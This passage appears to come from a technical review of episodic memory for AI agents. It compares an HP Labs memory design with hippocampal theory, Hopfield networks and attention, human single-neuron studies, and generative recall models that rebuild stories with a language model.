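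Derbinsky and colleagues tested an improved version on a robot task in which the agent explored a building with 100 offices and then patrolled it. The agent stored nearly 109 million episodes in 12 hours. The search time for a query about when it had been heading for a particular doorway grew with the length of the run but stayed under 50 milliseconds, their limit for reacting in real time. They estimated that the search time would stay under this limit for more than three days. The improvement made little difference in most of their other tasks, and according to the manual, a search has to inspect every episode in the worst case.

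Soar has a large advantage over the HP Labs design, however, because its agent received objects, rooms and doorways as symbols, and each one always had the same symbol. The HP Labs system has to get this consistency from neural networks and maintain it over time, because Murphy and colleagues want their agent to go on learning after deployment. If new training changes how the networks encode a mug, the old records will no longer match new views of it, and the networks may reconstruct the mug wrongly from those records. The designer would have to freeze these networks or convert the old records after each round of training.

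### Features that describe one property each

A query can ignore colour only if the vector stores colour separately from the object's other properties. Researchers call a representation disentangled when changing one property changes only one dimension of the vector. If colour and size are mixed across two dimensions, ignoring either dimension loses information about both properties.

Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that producing such features is an open problem, and cite the best-known negative result. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that a system can't learn disentangled features from unlabelled data alone, unless its designers build in assumptions about both the model and the data. A simple case shows why. Let $c$ stand for colour and $s$ for size, and suppose the two are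 independent and follow the same bell curve. Now define

$$u = \frac{c+s}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{c-s}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Then $u$ and $v$ are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A network that uses $u$ and $v$ can produce the same images as one that uses $c$ and $s$, so no number of unlabelled images will show which pair is right. The theorem extends this to any set of independent properties.

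Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the properties. Method and settings together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point of training. The researchers found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels, so an engineer building a memory might not know whether the "colour" tree contains colour. They also found no sign that better-separated features helped a later system learn from fewer examples, although they caution that their models separated the properties poorly.

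The theorem does not rule out the HP Labs design, because the design doesn't require learning without labels. An engineer could label colour and size and train one dimension for each, but queries could then leave out only labelled properties.

Since 2024, researchers have made progress in separating properties by choosing better built-in assumptions. *Tripod* (Hsu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024) combines three. Its network rounds each dimension to one of 12 values, keeps the dimensions statistically independent, and limits how far one dimension alters the effect of another. It averaged 0.64 across four sets of images, compared with 0.55 and 0.44 for two earlier methods, on a scale where 1 means that each dimension carries information about only one property. It scored 0.80 on rendered images of simple shapes but only 0.54 on images from a real robotic apparatus. Rounding to 144 values instead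 of 12 did more harm than removing either of the other two assumptions. Coarse rounding also suits a search tree, because it makes repeated matches more likely. But Hsu and colleagues note that models still separate properties much less well than people do, even on carefully prepared images.

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, proved that a system can recover the separate properties without labels under two conditions. One concerns the function $f$ that turns the properties $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ into an image:

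$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}^{\top} \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = 0 \quad \text{for } i \neq j$$

This means that changing one property alters the image in a direction at right angles to the change from any other property. The other condition is that every combination of values can occur. The mixed pair $u$ and $v$ fails this condition when colour and size have fixed limits, because an object with the highest possible $u$ must have both the highest colour value and the largest size, which leaves only one possible $v$. Simon and colleagues present their proof as a challenge to the claim that learning without labels is impossible, but it is compatible with the theorem of Locatello and colleagues because the proof assumes the two conditions.

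Simon and colleagues experimented on artificial data with three, six or nine properties. Networks trained without the right-angle condition fitted the data but did not recover the properties, while networks trained with it often recovered them almost perfectly. They also examined variational autoencoders (VAEs), which Murphy and colleagues used in their prototype. A VAE compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. A standard VAE favours the right-angle condition by default, and when Simon and colleagues removed this tendency, its separation score on images of 3D shapes fell from 0.53 to 0.18. They add that VAEs tend to succeed on artificial images and fail in more complex settings.

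Evidence from real images is mixed. In *Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025), a model trained on labelled artificial images transferred well to real microscope images. The researchers chose microscopy partly because fairly few properties vary in these images. *Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement* (2026) reports that giving each property its own dimension breaks down on real artistic images, where style and content affect each other. A kitchen, with its shadows, reflections and half-hidden objects, is probably closer to the artistic images in this respect.

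Separate features might also limit catastrophic forgetting. Rawlinson and Kowadlo (2026) argue in *Active perception and disentangled representations allow continual, episodic zero and few-shot learning* that overlapping representations interfere with each other when a network needs large, rapid updates. Such interference matters less for the HP Labs store, which writes a new record instead of changing the network's weights.

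### Features that ignore the viewpoint

Invariance is easier to train for. Murphy and colleagues used contrastive learning, in which a network learns to give similar vectors to different views of one object and dissimilar vectors to different objects. *Dual Pose-invariant Embeddings* (2024) later extended this idea to a network with one set of vectors for an object's category and another for the individual object. The network separated both categories and individual objects more clearly than earlier methods with a single set. A memory built on it could distinguish a request for any mug from one for a particular mug. *A Dataset and Framework for Learning State-invariant Object Representations* (2024) extends invariance from changes of viewpoint to changes in the object's own state, which would also help a memory.

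But invariance conflicts with the design's other requirements in two ways. First, the usual contrastive training gives the network no reason to keep one property in each dimension, which the trees need. The training depends only on the distances between vectors, and those would stay the same if all the vectors were rotated together, mixing colour with size. Second, even if the sense block separates the properties, the next network may mix them again unless its training also penalises mixing. Murphy and colleagues accept that obtaining both kinds of feature at once is a serious challenge, but believe it is worth the effort because it makes the memory much simpler.

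The other conflict is with generative recall. An invariant vector leaves out the angle from which the robot saw the mug, which the robot needs to recreate the image. Murphy and colleagues say that the system should be able to turn invariant features back into a form from which the VAE can rebuild its input, but they don't explain where it would get the missing angle. "Red mug on table" doesn't record where the camera was. If asked to show where it had been, the robot could generate a believable picture of the kitchen from a viewpoint it might never have had. Saving the camera's position with each of the 40 changes would take little storage and would solve this for those moments, but not for the time between them.

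## How can part of a memory bring back the whole?

The HP Labs store has to search for a matching record before it can bring back an event. In the leading theory of the hippocampus, recall needs no search because the cells active during an event strengthen their connections with each other, so that later a few of them can set off the rest. This is called pattern completion. It fails if the patterns for different events overlap too much, so the theory also requires pattern separation.

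### The circuit theory

Rolls (2017), in *The storage and recall of memories in the hippocampo-cortical system*, sets out the theory in full. It began in 1971, when David Marr showed how a network whose cells connect back to each other could complete a pattern. Marr did not identify area CA3 of the hippocampus as the site of this process. Rolls and others proposed CA3 in the 1980s because its cells connect heavily with one another. Treves and Rolls then calculated what each of a CA3 cell's inputs could contribute. The counts below are for rats.

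| Input to each CA3 cell | Connections | Role in the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Mossy fibres from the dentate gyrus | About 46, strong | Impose a new pattern during learning |
| Perforant path, directly from the entorhinal cortex | About 4,000, weak | Deliver the cue during recall |
| Recurrent connections from other CA3 cells | About 12,000 | Link the cells of one event and complete the pattern |

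On the noisy evening at the cinema, cells in the dentate gyrus inhibit one another so that only a few fire. Each CA3 cell receives input from so few dentate cells that the set of CA3 cells that fires is close to random, so a second visit activates a different set. The connections among the active CA3 cells strengthen, as do the connections to them from entorhinal cells that were firing at the time. Rolls estimates that this could take as little as a second.

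When the man appears in the bus queue, the entorhinal cells that respond to him send a signal to CA3 along the perforant path. This input is too weak to impose a new pattern, but it can activate some of the cells in the original pattern, and the recurrent connections then activate the others. The completed pattern passes through CA1 and back to the cortex, where connections that strengthened during the evening help restore the original activity.

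When a new situation resembles an old one, the hippocampus could either complete the old memory or store a new one. Using different inputs for learning and recall helps determine which it does. Rolls suggests that acetylcholine, a chemical signal in the brain, favours storage by weakening the recurrent connections while an animal is learning.

Several animal experiments fit the theory. Rats learned in a single trial which of two flavours of food belonged at which place. A drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which synapses need in order to strengthen, impaired their memory when injected into the hippocampus before learning, but not when injected before the test. A drug that blocks ordinary transmission between cells also impaired recall. Other work located part of the process in CA3. Rats with CA3 lesions could still find a place they had learned, but finding a place from only a few of the usual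 landmarks required working NMDA receptors in CA3.

Separation is harder to observe because it requires comparing the dentate gyrus's input with its output. Madar, Ewell and Jones (2019), in *Pattern separation of spiketrains in hippocampal neurons*, did this in slices of mouse brain. They stimulated the incoming fibres and found that the dentate cells' outputs were less alike than the inputs, and that CA3 cells amplified the difference. A slice can't show whether an animal uses this to keep two memories apart.

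### Hopfield's network

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a much simpler network that completes patterns in a similar way. Each neuron has the value 1 or −1, and a memory is a list of these values. To store memories $x^1, x^2, \ldots$, the network sets the connection between neurons $i$ and $j$ to

$$w_{ij} = \sum_{\mu} x_i^{\mu} x_j^{\mu}$$

A connection therefore becomes more positive each time its two neurons have the same value in a memory, and more negative each time they differ. To recall, the network starts from a cue $q$ and repeatedly updates every neuron:

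$$q_i \leftarrow \text{sign}\Big(\sum_j w_{ij} q_j\Big)$$

These updates never raise $E = -\tfrac{1}{2} q^{\top} W q$, which physicists call the energy. The state moves to lower energy until it reaches a pattern that no longer changes, ideally the stored memory nearest to the cue.

Suppose a network of four neurons stores A = (1, 1, 1, 1), B = (1, −1, 1, −1) and C = (1, 1, −1, −1). The cue is (0, 1, 1, 0), where 0 means unknown. Multiplying the cue by the connections gives the sum of the three memories, each multiplied by its overlap (dot product) with the cue. The overlaps are 2, 0 and 0, so the sum is (2, 2, 2, 2), and taking the signs gives A.

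Recall can go wrong with the cue (1, 1, 1, −1). It overlaps equally with all three memories, so the sum is (6, 2, 2, −2), which has the same signs as the cue. The network therefore stays in a state that was never stored, called a spurious state.

The network's capacity is also small. In *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020) put it at about 0.138 patterns per neuron if small errors are acceptable, or 138 patterns for 1,000 neurons. By that rule, four neurons could not hold one random pattern, but the example worked because A, B and C have zero overlap with each other.

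CA3 differs from Hopfield's network in that each cell connects with only a small share of the others, and few cells are active at once. For this case, Treves and Rolls derived an approximate maximum number of memories:

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{C}{a \ln(1/a)}\, k$$

Here $C$ is the number of recurrent connections per cell, $a$ is the sparseness (roughly the share of cells active in one memory), and $k$ is a factor of about 0.2 to 0.3. With 12,000 connections per cell and a sparseness of 0.02, the rat's CA3 could hold about 36,000 memories. A Hopfield network with 12,000 connections per neuron would hold about 1,700. Most of the difference comes from sparse activity, so in this theory CA3 needs the dentate gyrus for capacity as well as for keeping similar events apart.

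Exceeding 36,000 memories can destroy much of what the network has already stored. Rolls therefore expects the hippocampus to overwrite old memories, perhaps after days, weeks or months, and sees this as one reason for transferring information to the cortex.

A more recent model, Vector-HaSH, is designed to avoid the problem by separating the index from the content. *Bridging Silicon and the Hippocampus* (Chuma, Otsuka and Sato, 2026) describes how a fixed set of states based on the entorhinal cortex supplies the addresses, and learning attaches content to them. The model can recover an address without using the connections that hold the content, but the content becomes less accurate as memories interfere with each other.

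### From Hopfield's network to attention

Modern Hopfield networks increase capacity by giving much more weight to the memories that best match the cue. In the version by Ramsauer and colleagues, values can be any number, and the stored patterns form the columns of a matrix $X$. One update is

$$q^{\text{new}} = X\, \text{softmax}(\beta X^{\top} q)$$

The network computes the overlap between the cue and each memory, multiplies it by $\beta$, and applies the softmax function, which turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. The new state is the weighted average of the memories. A larger $\beta$ puts more of the weight on the best match.

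With the same three memories and the cue (0, 1, 1, 0), the overlaps are again 2, 0 and 0. At $\beta = 2$, the weight on A is $e^4/(e^4 + 1 + 1)$, or about 0.96. At $\beta = 0.5$, it is $e/(e + 2)$, or about 0.58.

| | $\beta = 2$ | $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on A, B and C | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 |
| State after one update | (1.00, 0.96, 0.96, 0.93) | (1.00, 0.58, 0.58, 0.15) |
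| State after many updates | A, to two decimal places | (1.00, 0.33, 0.33, −0.33) |

At $\beta = 2$ the network has almost recovered A after one step. At $\beta = 0.5$ it produces a blend, and further updates take it to the plain average of all three memories. It would end there even if the cue were a complete copy of A. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that the network settles near the average of all the memories when none is well separated from the others, and that it can settle on a blend of a few memories that resemble one another.

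If the memories are well separated, a single update usually recovers the right one, and the number of memories the network can store grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in each pattern. For one choice of settings, their theorem guarantees that the network can store only about seven random patterns with 20 dimensions, but tens of billions with 100. Real events can be much more alike than random patterns. Two evenings at the same cinema would have very similar codes, and the network would tend to blend them unless something separated the codes first.

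The update is also the formula for attention, the operation that a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) uses to combine information from different parts of its input. Each position in the text supplies a key and a value, and the current position supplies a query. Attention compares the query with all the keys and returns a weighted average of the values:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

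The two formulas match when $\beta = 1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. According to *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025), this gives single-head attention, provided the head uses the stored patterns directly as keys and values. With four dimensions, $\beta$ is 0.5, which produced the blend above. Training can enlarge the queries and keys, which has the same effect as raising $\beta$. Ramsauer and colleagues found that attention in a transformer's first layers mostly averages over everything, while higher layers average over a subset.

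Despite this identity, attention in a language model differs from memory in the hippocampus. Attention completes patterns only among the items in the context window, which are gone when the session ends. It also keeps every item separately, whereas CA3 has to store all its memories in one set of connections.

### Completing an event and finding a similar record

As $\beta$ grows, softmax puts nearly all the weight on the closest match, and the update becomes a search for the most similar record. The vector search that most language-model agents use is therefore closely related to pattern completion, though the two differ in practice.

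One difference between Hopfield's network and vector search is the cue. In Hopfield's network, the cue is a piece of the stored pattern, and unknown values, entered as 0, don't affect the comparison. Vector search converts the query into a complete embedding. The embedding of "the man in the bus queue" isn't a partial copy of the cinema note's embedding, so the search finds the note only if the two texts have similar meanings.

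Vector search and pattern completion also differ in what they return. Vector search returns whole notes, so it recovers the whole evening if one note describes all of it. If the agent described the man in one note and the film in another, a search for the man may return the first note and several notes about other noisy people. It is unlikely to return the note about the film, which isn't similar to the query. Pattern completion would bring back the film because the man and the film occurred together. A designer can add such links explicitly, as HippoRAG does with the graph it searches.

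A Hopfield network can also blend stored events into one that never happened, whereas a vector search always returns something the agent stored, even when nothing in the store is relevant. In a record that people may want to audit, a false event is a more serious error than an irrelevant one.

### Do people recall events as wholes?

If people complete patterns, remembering one part of an event should make them more likely to remember the other parts, and parts nobody asked about should also come back. Horner, Bisby and colleagues (2015) tested both predictions in 26 people in *Evidence for holistic episodic recollection via hippocampal pattern completion*.

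Each participant learned 36 "events" made up of places, famous people, objects and animals, such as a kitchen, Barack Obama and a hammer. They saw only one pair at a time, mixed with pairs from other events, and spent six seconds imagining the two things interacting. Half the events were closed loops of three things, and participants studied all three pairs. The other half were chains of four things joined by three pairs, so the things at the two ends never appeared together. Both kinds took the same amount of study. In the test, participants saw one item and chose its partner from six options.

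For the closed loops, people who got one part of an event right also got the others right more often than their overall accuracy would predict ($t(25) = 2.57$, $p < 0.05$). The chains showed no such link, and their trend was slightly in the opposite direction. A simulated CA3-type network showed the same difference. A closed loop provides two routes to each item, since the kitchen can lead to the hammer directly or through Obama, whereas a chain provides only one.

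Horner and colleagues used brain scans to test the second prediction. They identified cortical regions that responded to places, to people, and to objects or animals. When someone saw the kitchen and had to pick the person, the region for objects was more active for closed loops than for chains ($t(25) = 3.40$, $p < 0.01$), although the question didn't concern the object. Participants with more of this extra activity also had a larger difference in hippocampal activity between closed loops and chains. Afterwards, participants reported that the third item had come to mind more often for closed loops.

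A store that looked up each pair independently would not produce these results. But the effects are averages, and the link between hippocampus and cortex is a correlation across 26 people, so the study doesn't establish that the hippocampus caused the cortical activity. The scans also treated the hippocampus as a whole. *Holistic Recollection via Pattern Completion Involves Hippocampal Subfield CA3* followed up with a method that could distinguish its parts, and linked the effect to CA3. Joensen, Ashton and colleagues (2024), in *An Enduring Role for Hippocampal Pattern Completion*, found that the hippocampus still contributed 24 hours after learning, though regions outside it had begun to contribute too.

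### Does the human hippocampus separate patterns?

The human evidence for separation is more disputed. Much of it relies on brain activity falling when someone sees the same picture again. *Extra-hippocampal contributions to pattern separation* describes a study that showed people new pictures, exact repeats, and pictures very similar to earlier ones. In a region covering the dentate gyrus and CA3, the response to similar pictures was as strong as the response to new ones. Other parts of the medial temporal lobe did not respond this way. However, the scans averaged over very many neurons, and *Plasticity of hippocampal memories in humans* points out that the pictures showed single objects, not events.

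Quian Quiroga (2020), in *No Pattern Separation in the Human Hippocampus*, argued from recordings of single neurons in people with epilepsy that pattern separation may not occur in humans. Some of these neurons, called concept cells, respond to a particular person in different photographs and to the person's written or spoken name. Many also respond to other people the patient associates with that person. If such cells take part in every memory that involves the person, those memories overlap. Quian Quiroga also argued that having separate cells for every combination of object and place would require too many neurons.

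Rolls (2021), in *On pattern separation in the primate, including human, hippocampus*, replied that separation has to be tested in the dentate gyrus and CA3, using events that people learn in one trial, whereas the patients had needed about six. The theory also predicts overlap after learning, since by then either the person or the place will bring back the whole pattern. Memory capacity depends on the number of connections per cell and the sparseness of the code, not on how many combinations of neurons are possible.

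*Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (Rey, Panagiotaropoulos, Quian Quiroga and colleagues, 2025) reports a direct test of overlapping memories. Nine patients learned two stories about each of two people or places. In one story, the patient meets the actor Jackie Chan at the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas. Of 737 recorded units (single neurons or small groups) in the hippocampus and amygdala, 33 responded to one of the people or places, and only one of those 33 responded differently to the two stories during learning. None of the 22 that the researchers could analyse during recall did. A computer program that used all the recorded activity identified the person or place 84% of the time and the story 46% of the time. Guessing would give 50% for each.

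Rey and colleagues conclude that a memory consists of a combination of context-independent cells, with one group for the person and another for the place. The result is strong for the cells they sampled, but the patients went through the stories 10 to 15 times, so Rolls's objection about one-trial learning still applies. They also couldn't tell from the electrodes which part of the hippocampus a cell was in.

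Experiments with one-trial learning suggest the opposite. Kolibius, Roux and colleagues (2023), in *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans*, asked 16 patients to imagine a story linking an animal to two pictures of faces or places, then tested each story once. Of 585 hippocampal neurons, 136 fired strongly during both the learning and the recall of particular stories, significantly more than in shuffled data. The researchers excluded cells that responded to the animal alone, and a second experiment gave a similar result. This 23% does not measure how sparse the code is, because each neuron could qualify on any story. After the researchers adjusted for the smaller number of forgotten stories, these cells were no more common for remembered stories than for forgotten ones.

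Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, object that one trial is too few to show a reliable response, and that patients may have thought of the same person or place both times. They add that no two stories shared a person, so the experiment didn't test whether the cells respond differently to overlapping memories.

In *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus*, Tallman, Steinmetz and Wixted (2025) looked for a much sparser signal in recordings of 736 hippocampal neurons from another group's recognition test. A few neurons seemed to respond very strongly to a few old pictures, and removing the top 0.25% of responses eliminated the effect. The difference between old and new pictures was not significant in the hippocampus overall ($p = 0.070$), but it was clear for pictures that had raised a neuron's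 firing during learning ($p = 0.004$). The amygdala showed no such effect. Rey and colleagues could easily have missed a code this sparse, because at one response in 400, four stories would activate only about seven of their 737 units.

The largest set of recordings, from 3,506 neurons in 97 patients, comes from *Cellular code for mnemonic pattern separation in the human hippocampus* (Kurilenko, Mosher and colleagues, 2026). Patients saw new pictures similar enough to earlier ones to cause false memories. Some neurons responded differently to new pictures that patients wrongly recognised than to old pictures they correctly recognised. Without these cells, hippocampal activity no longer showed a graded signal of memory strength. The brain can evidently keep a distinction that is missing from the person's answer, which is good evidence for some form of separation. But these cells were spread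 across the brain, and recognising a picture is a simpler task than keeping apart two events involving the same person.

Context-independent cells alone would have difficulty with that task. Suppose the man shouts at the cinema, a woman sleeps at the cinema, and the man sleeps on a bus. If memory consists only of links between pairs of these elements, "man" and "cinema" are each linked to both "shouting" and "sleeping", so the two cues together don't identify what he did at the cinema. One extra cell or record for each event would remove the ambiguity. An agent that uses the same code for the man every time it sees him needs such a record, whether or not the human hippocampus has one.

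## What does it mean for recall to be generative, and what does it cost in accuracy?

In generative recall, an agent stores a compact code for an event instead of a complete copy, then rebuilds the event from that code, using general knowledge to fill in what the code leaves out. For example, someone's memory of the noisy evening at the cinema may hold little more than the place, the man and the shouting. When describing the evening, this person may also mention the dark, the rows of seats and people turning round to look, drawing on what they know usually happens at a cinema. Most of these added details will be right, because cinemas are much alike, but if nobody turned round that evening, the description contains an error that looks just like the rest of it.

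The idea that recall is generative predates the medial temporal lobe research from which Murphy and colleagues took it. It came from observing the mistakes people make when they retell a story.

### Retelling a story and imagining a scene

In a study published in 1932, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett gave students an unfamiliar story, "The War of the Ghosts", and asked them to recall it after different intervals. Their versions shifted towards what they already knew about the world, and the shift grew with time, according to *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* (Spens and Burgess, 2026). When Bergman and Roediger replicated the experiment in 1999, the share of recalled statements with major distortions also grew with time.

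If people rebuild past events when they remember them, they may use the same process to imagine scenes that never happened. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007), in *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, tested this with five patients whose hippocampus was damaged on both sides, and ten matched controls. Each person imagined ten scenes, such as a beach, a museum or next Christmas, and described them in as much detail as possible. The researchers scored the richness of the descriptions from 0 to 60. The patients averaged 27.5 and the controls 45.1.

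The patients mentioned fewer objects, sensations and thoughts than the controls, but their main weakness was in fitting the scene together. They tended to report a collection of separate images, and they scored 0.10 on an index of spatial coherence, against 3.68 for the controls. Giving one patient relevant pictures, sounds and smells did not help, so a failure to think of suitable objects probably wasn't the cause. Hassabis and colleagues concluded that the hippocampus may supply the spatial setting into which people fit the details of a remembered or imagined event.

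One of the five patients, P01, imagined scenes normally despite severe amnesia. *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* (Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis, 2010) describes a second such patient, Jon, who had been amnesic since early in life. Both men had lost about half the volume of each hippocampus, and brain scans showed activity in the remaining tissue.

In *Role of the hippocampus in remembering the past and imagining the future* (2010), Squire, van der Horst and colleagues got different results from five patients with hippocampal damage and one with larger MTL lesions. All had some difficulty remembering recent events, but they could recount events from the remote past and imagine plausible events in the near future as well as healthy people.

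Poor memory during the task might explain the conflict. Dede, Wixted and colleagues (2016), in *Autobiographical memory, future imagining, and the medial temporal lobe*, noticed that patients who went off on a tangent had trouble getting back to their story. When the experimenter's questions kept participants on track, both groups gave more detail, and the patients described the distant past as fully as the controls did. Hassabis's group had tried to prevent this problem by keeping a reminder of the task in front of their patients, and those patients didn't repeat themselves as someone who kept forgetting might.

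In *Sparing of spatial mental imagery in patients with hippocampal lesions*, Squire gave six patients tasks that required almost no memory, such as mentally folding a flat pattern into a cube or rotating a letter. The patients did as well as controls on these tasks, but worse when he later tested their memory for the materials. For example, they got 69% correct on the positions of objects, against 83% for controls. A letter or a cube is much simpler than a scene such as a beach, however, and Squire accepts that more elaborate images might need the hippocampus.

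The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that the two groups studied different kinds of brain damage. Seven of the patients who had trouble constructing scenes in this and a later study had limbic encephalitis, an inflammation that can also harm regions outside the MTL. Squire's patients became amnesic after their brains ran short of oxygen. Tissue that still worked might also have helped his patients, as it may have helped P01 and Jon. Squire doubts this, because two earlier patients with similar shrinkage turned out after death to have lost nearly all their hippocampal neurons.

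Both sides could accept that the brain builds scenes, but they disagree about where it does so. K.C., who could not say what he would be doing later the same day, could still create and manipulate mental images. If Squire is right, the cortex builds most of the scene and the hippocampus contributes the particulars of past events. Most computer models of generative recall divide the work in roughly this way.

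### From an image to a code and back

The variational autoencoder (VAE) in the HP Labs prototype has two halves: an encoder that turns an image $x$ into a code $z$, whose numbers are called latent variables, and a decoder that turns $z$ back into an image $\hat{x}$. For each latent variable, the encoder gives a range of likely values instead of a single one, and the network draws a value from this range. Training adjusts both halves to reduce

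$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term measures how much the rebuilt image differs from the original. The second measures how far $q(z\mid x)$, the distribution of codes for this image, is from $p(z)$, a standard bell curve that is the same for every image. If the two distributions are identical, the code carries no information about the image, and the decoder can only produce something typical of its training data. A larger $\beta$ penalises the difference more heavily during training, which makes the code less informative.

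Because $p(z)$ is known, a VAE can also generate new images by drawing a code from the bell curve and decoding it. In *The hippocampus as a generative model*, Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues trace this ability to an earlier network, the Helmholtz machine, which learned in two alternating phases. In the "wake" phase, the network inferred the causes of real data. In the "sleep" phase, it generated examples from causes it had sampled, so the correct answers were available for training its inference.

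In *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation*, Spens and Burgess (2024) modeled human memory with a modern Hopfield network as the hippocampus and a VAE as the cortex. They chose the Hopfield network because it can store an image after one exposure. They stored 10,000 images of simple 3D shapes in it, then fed it random noise, which made it settle on one stored image after another. They trained the VAE on these replayed images until it could rebuild a whole image from part of one.

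In a fuller version, the VAE encodes and rebuilds each new image before anything is stored, and the system compares the result with the original pixel by pixel. The Hopfield network stores the VAE's code, plus any pixels whose error exceeds a threshold. During recall, the decoder rebuilds a typical image from the code, and the system overwrites the corresponding pixels with the stored ones.

The threshold determines how much the system stores and how accurately it recalls. Suppose an image has four pixels with values 0.20, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.10, and the decoder rebuilds them as 0.25, 0.70, 0.30 and 0.15. The errors are 0.05, 0.10, 0.45 and 0.05.

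| Error threshold | Pixels stored as well as the code | Total error after recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | Second and third | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | Third | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | None | 0.65 |

Spens and Burgess found the same pattern with 100 real test images. A higher threshold saved space but produced images that were more typical and less accurate.

The errors resembled several that people make. Some people remember an unusually close-up photograph as showing more of the scene than it did, and an unusually distant one as showing less. The VAE also shifted images towards the distance that was usual in its training data. People who study a list of related words often "remember" a related word that was not on the list. After training on the words in simple stories, the model often did this too, and more often with longer lists, as people do.

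The 2024 model also offers an account of amnesia. Without the Hopfield network, it can't store new events or replay them. The VAE keeps what it has already learned as facts, but turning those facts back into a scene requires a pathway through the hippocampus and the cortex beside it. H.M., who kept old knowledge but could not recount old events, fits this description fairly well.

### A language model in place of the cortex

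Static images leave out the order of events. For their 2026 model, Spens and Burgess replaced the VAE with Mistral 7B, a language model, so that the "cortex" predicts the next word of a story instead of the pixels of an image. They tested it with 500 very short everyday stories. In one, a woman called Jane is nervous about a new job, oversleeps on her first day, arrives an hour late and makes a poor impression.

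To store a story, the system first converts it into an embedding. A small additional network turns this into a "gist vector", which the language model can read as though it were a single token. The system then splits the story into phrases at full stops, commas and conjunctions, and measures how poorly the gist predicts each phrase. The measure is perplexity:

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i \mid \text{gist}, w_1,\ldots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

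Here $w_1$ to $w_N$ are the tokens of the phrase and $p$ is the probability the language model gives to each. A phrase of two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 each has a perplexity of 2, while one with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04 has a perplexity of 50. The system keeps only the phrases with the highest perplexity.

To recall a story, the system finds the gist vector nearest to the query. It gives the language model this vector, the stored phrases and the story's first line, and the model writes out what happened. For a story about a girl's trip to an aquarium, the system kept the gist and the fact that she took a nap on the way. The language model rebuilt the visit but added that her favourite part was the shark tank, which was not in the original.

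Spens and Burgess compared five amounts of stored detail for the stories: nothing, the gist alone, the gist with one phrase, the gist with three phrases, and the full text. With nothing stored, the language model made up a continuation of the first line. Longer traces generally gave more accurate recall, and the gist with a few phrases was a compromise between size and accuracy.

The simulated hippocampus made almost no errors in these tests. Spens and Burgess checked that a pair of modern Hopfield networks could store the material, one to find a gist from a cue and the other to retrieve the details one character at a time. They then mostly skipped this storage and retrieval step to save computation. They didn't model forgetting in the hippocampus either, so the inaccuracies come from compressing and rebuilding the stories, not from retrieving the wrong one.

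### Consolidation and forgetting

To simulate consolidation, Spens and Burgess fine-tuned the language model on stories that it had rebuilt from their gist vectors. They left out the surprising phrases here so that the results would be easier to interpret. Afterwards, they asked the model to recall each story from its first line alone, with no help from the hippocampus. They then simulated forgetting by training it on new stories, 50 at a time, without any reminders of the old ones. Jane's story changed as follows:

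| Stage | Content of the story |
|---|---|
| Original | Jane is nervous, oversleeps, arrives an hour late and makes a poor impression |
| Rebuilt from the gist | She oversleeps, misses her alarm and gets lost looking for the office |
| Early consolidation | She is excited, works hard to learn the job and worries about mistakes |
| Late consolidation | She oversleeps, misses her alarm and has trouble finding the office |
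| Early forgetting | The job is a promotion that she earned by working long hours |
| Late forgetting | She is saving up to buy a house |

Jane never gets lost in the original story. The language model added that detail when it first reconstructed the story, then learned it along with the facts when it was trained on the reconstruction. Spens and Burgess describe the consolidated memory as an "approximation of an approximation".

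Training also taught the model facts it could use in a different form. Asked why Jane was late, it guessed a traffic delay before consolidation and answered that she had overslept afterwards. Its score on 50 such questions about the stories improved. However, Spens and Burgess say that the model forgot old stories faster than people would, and suggest that the brain has ways of protecting old memories that language models lack.

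In another experiment, a smaller language model learned rules from many sequences of places or family relationships, and could then combine two separate memories to answer a new question. Suppose one memory records that the kitchen is east of the office and the store room is south of the kitchen, and another records that the hall is west of the store room. The office must then be north of the hall. Giving the trained network both retrieved memories worked better than using only the memories or only the network. The same general knowledge that distorts a system's recall also helps it make inferences like this one.

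### Drift towards what the network already knows

Spens and Burgess next tested whether the distortions depend on what a network has learned before. They trained five copies of Mistral 7B, each on 1,000 Wikipedia articles about a different topic (politics, health, the universe, sport or nature). They then trained each copy on the original text of "The War of the Ghosts" and asked it to continue the story from its opening words.

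Each copy's retellings moved towards the subject of its earlier training. The copy trained on health articles wrote that a doctor bandaged a man's wound, the sport copy that the men played football, and the politics copy that they were acquitted of a charge. Spens and Burgess selected these examples from retellings generated at a high "temperature", a setting that makes a language model choose less likely words more often. The retellings were also distorted when the model always chose the likeliest word, but they contained fewer new words. The experiment strongly demonstrates that earlier learning shapes the errors. It doesn't measure how large the effect would be in ordinary use, where nobody would train a model so heavily on one subject just before giving it a single story.

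Recall can also change how a story ends. In an experiment by Raykov and colleagues, people watched videos that stopped before their natural end or ran past it. They often remembered an ending for the short videos and left out the extra part of the long ones. Spens and Burgess cut or lengthened 200 short stories in the same way, and their model made the same kinds of error as people, both before and after consolidation. When one story stopped during a guitarist's audition, the model recalled that he had got into the band.

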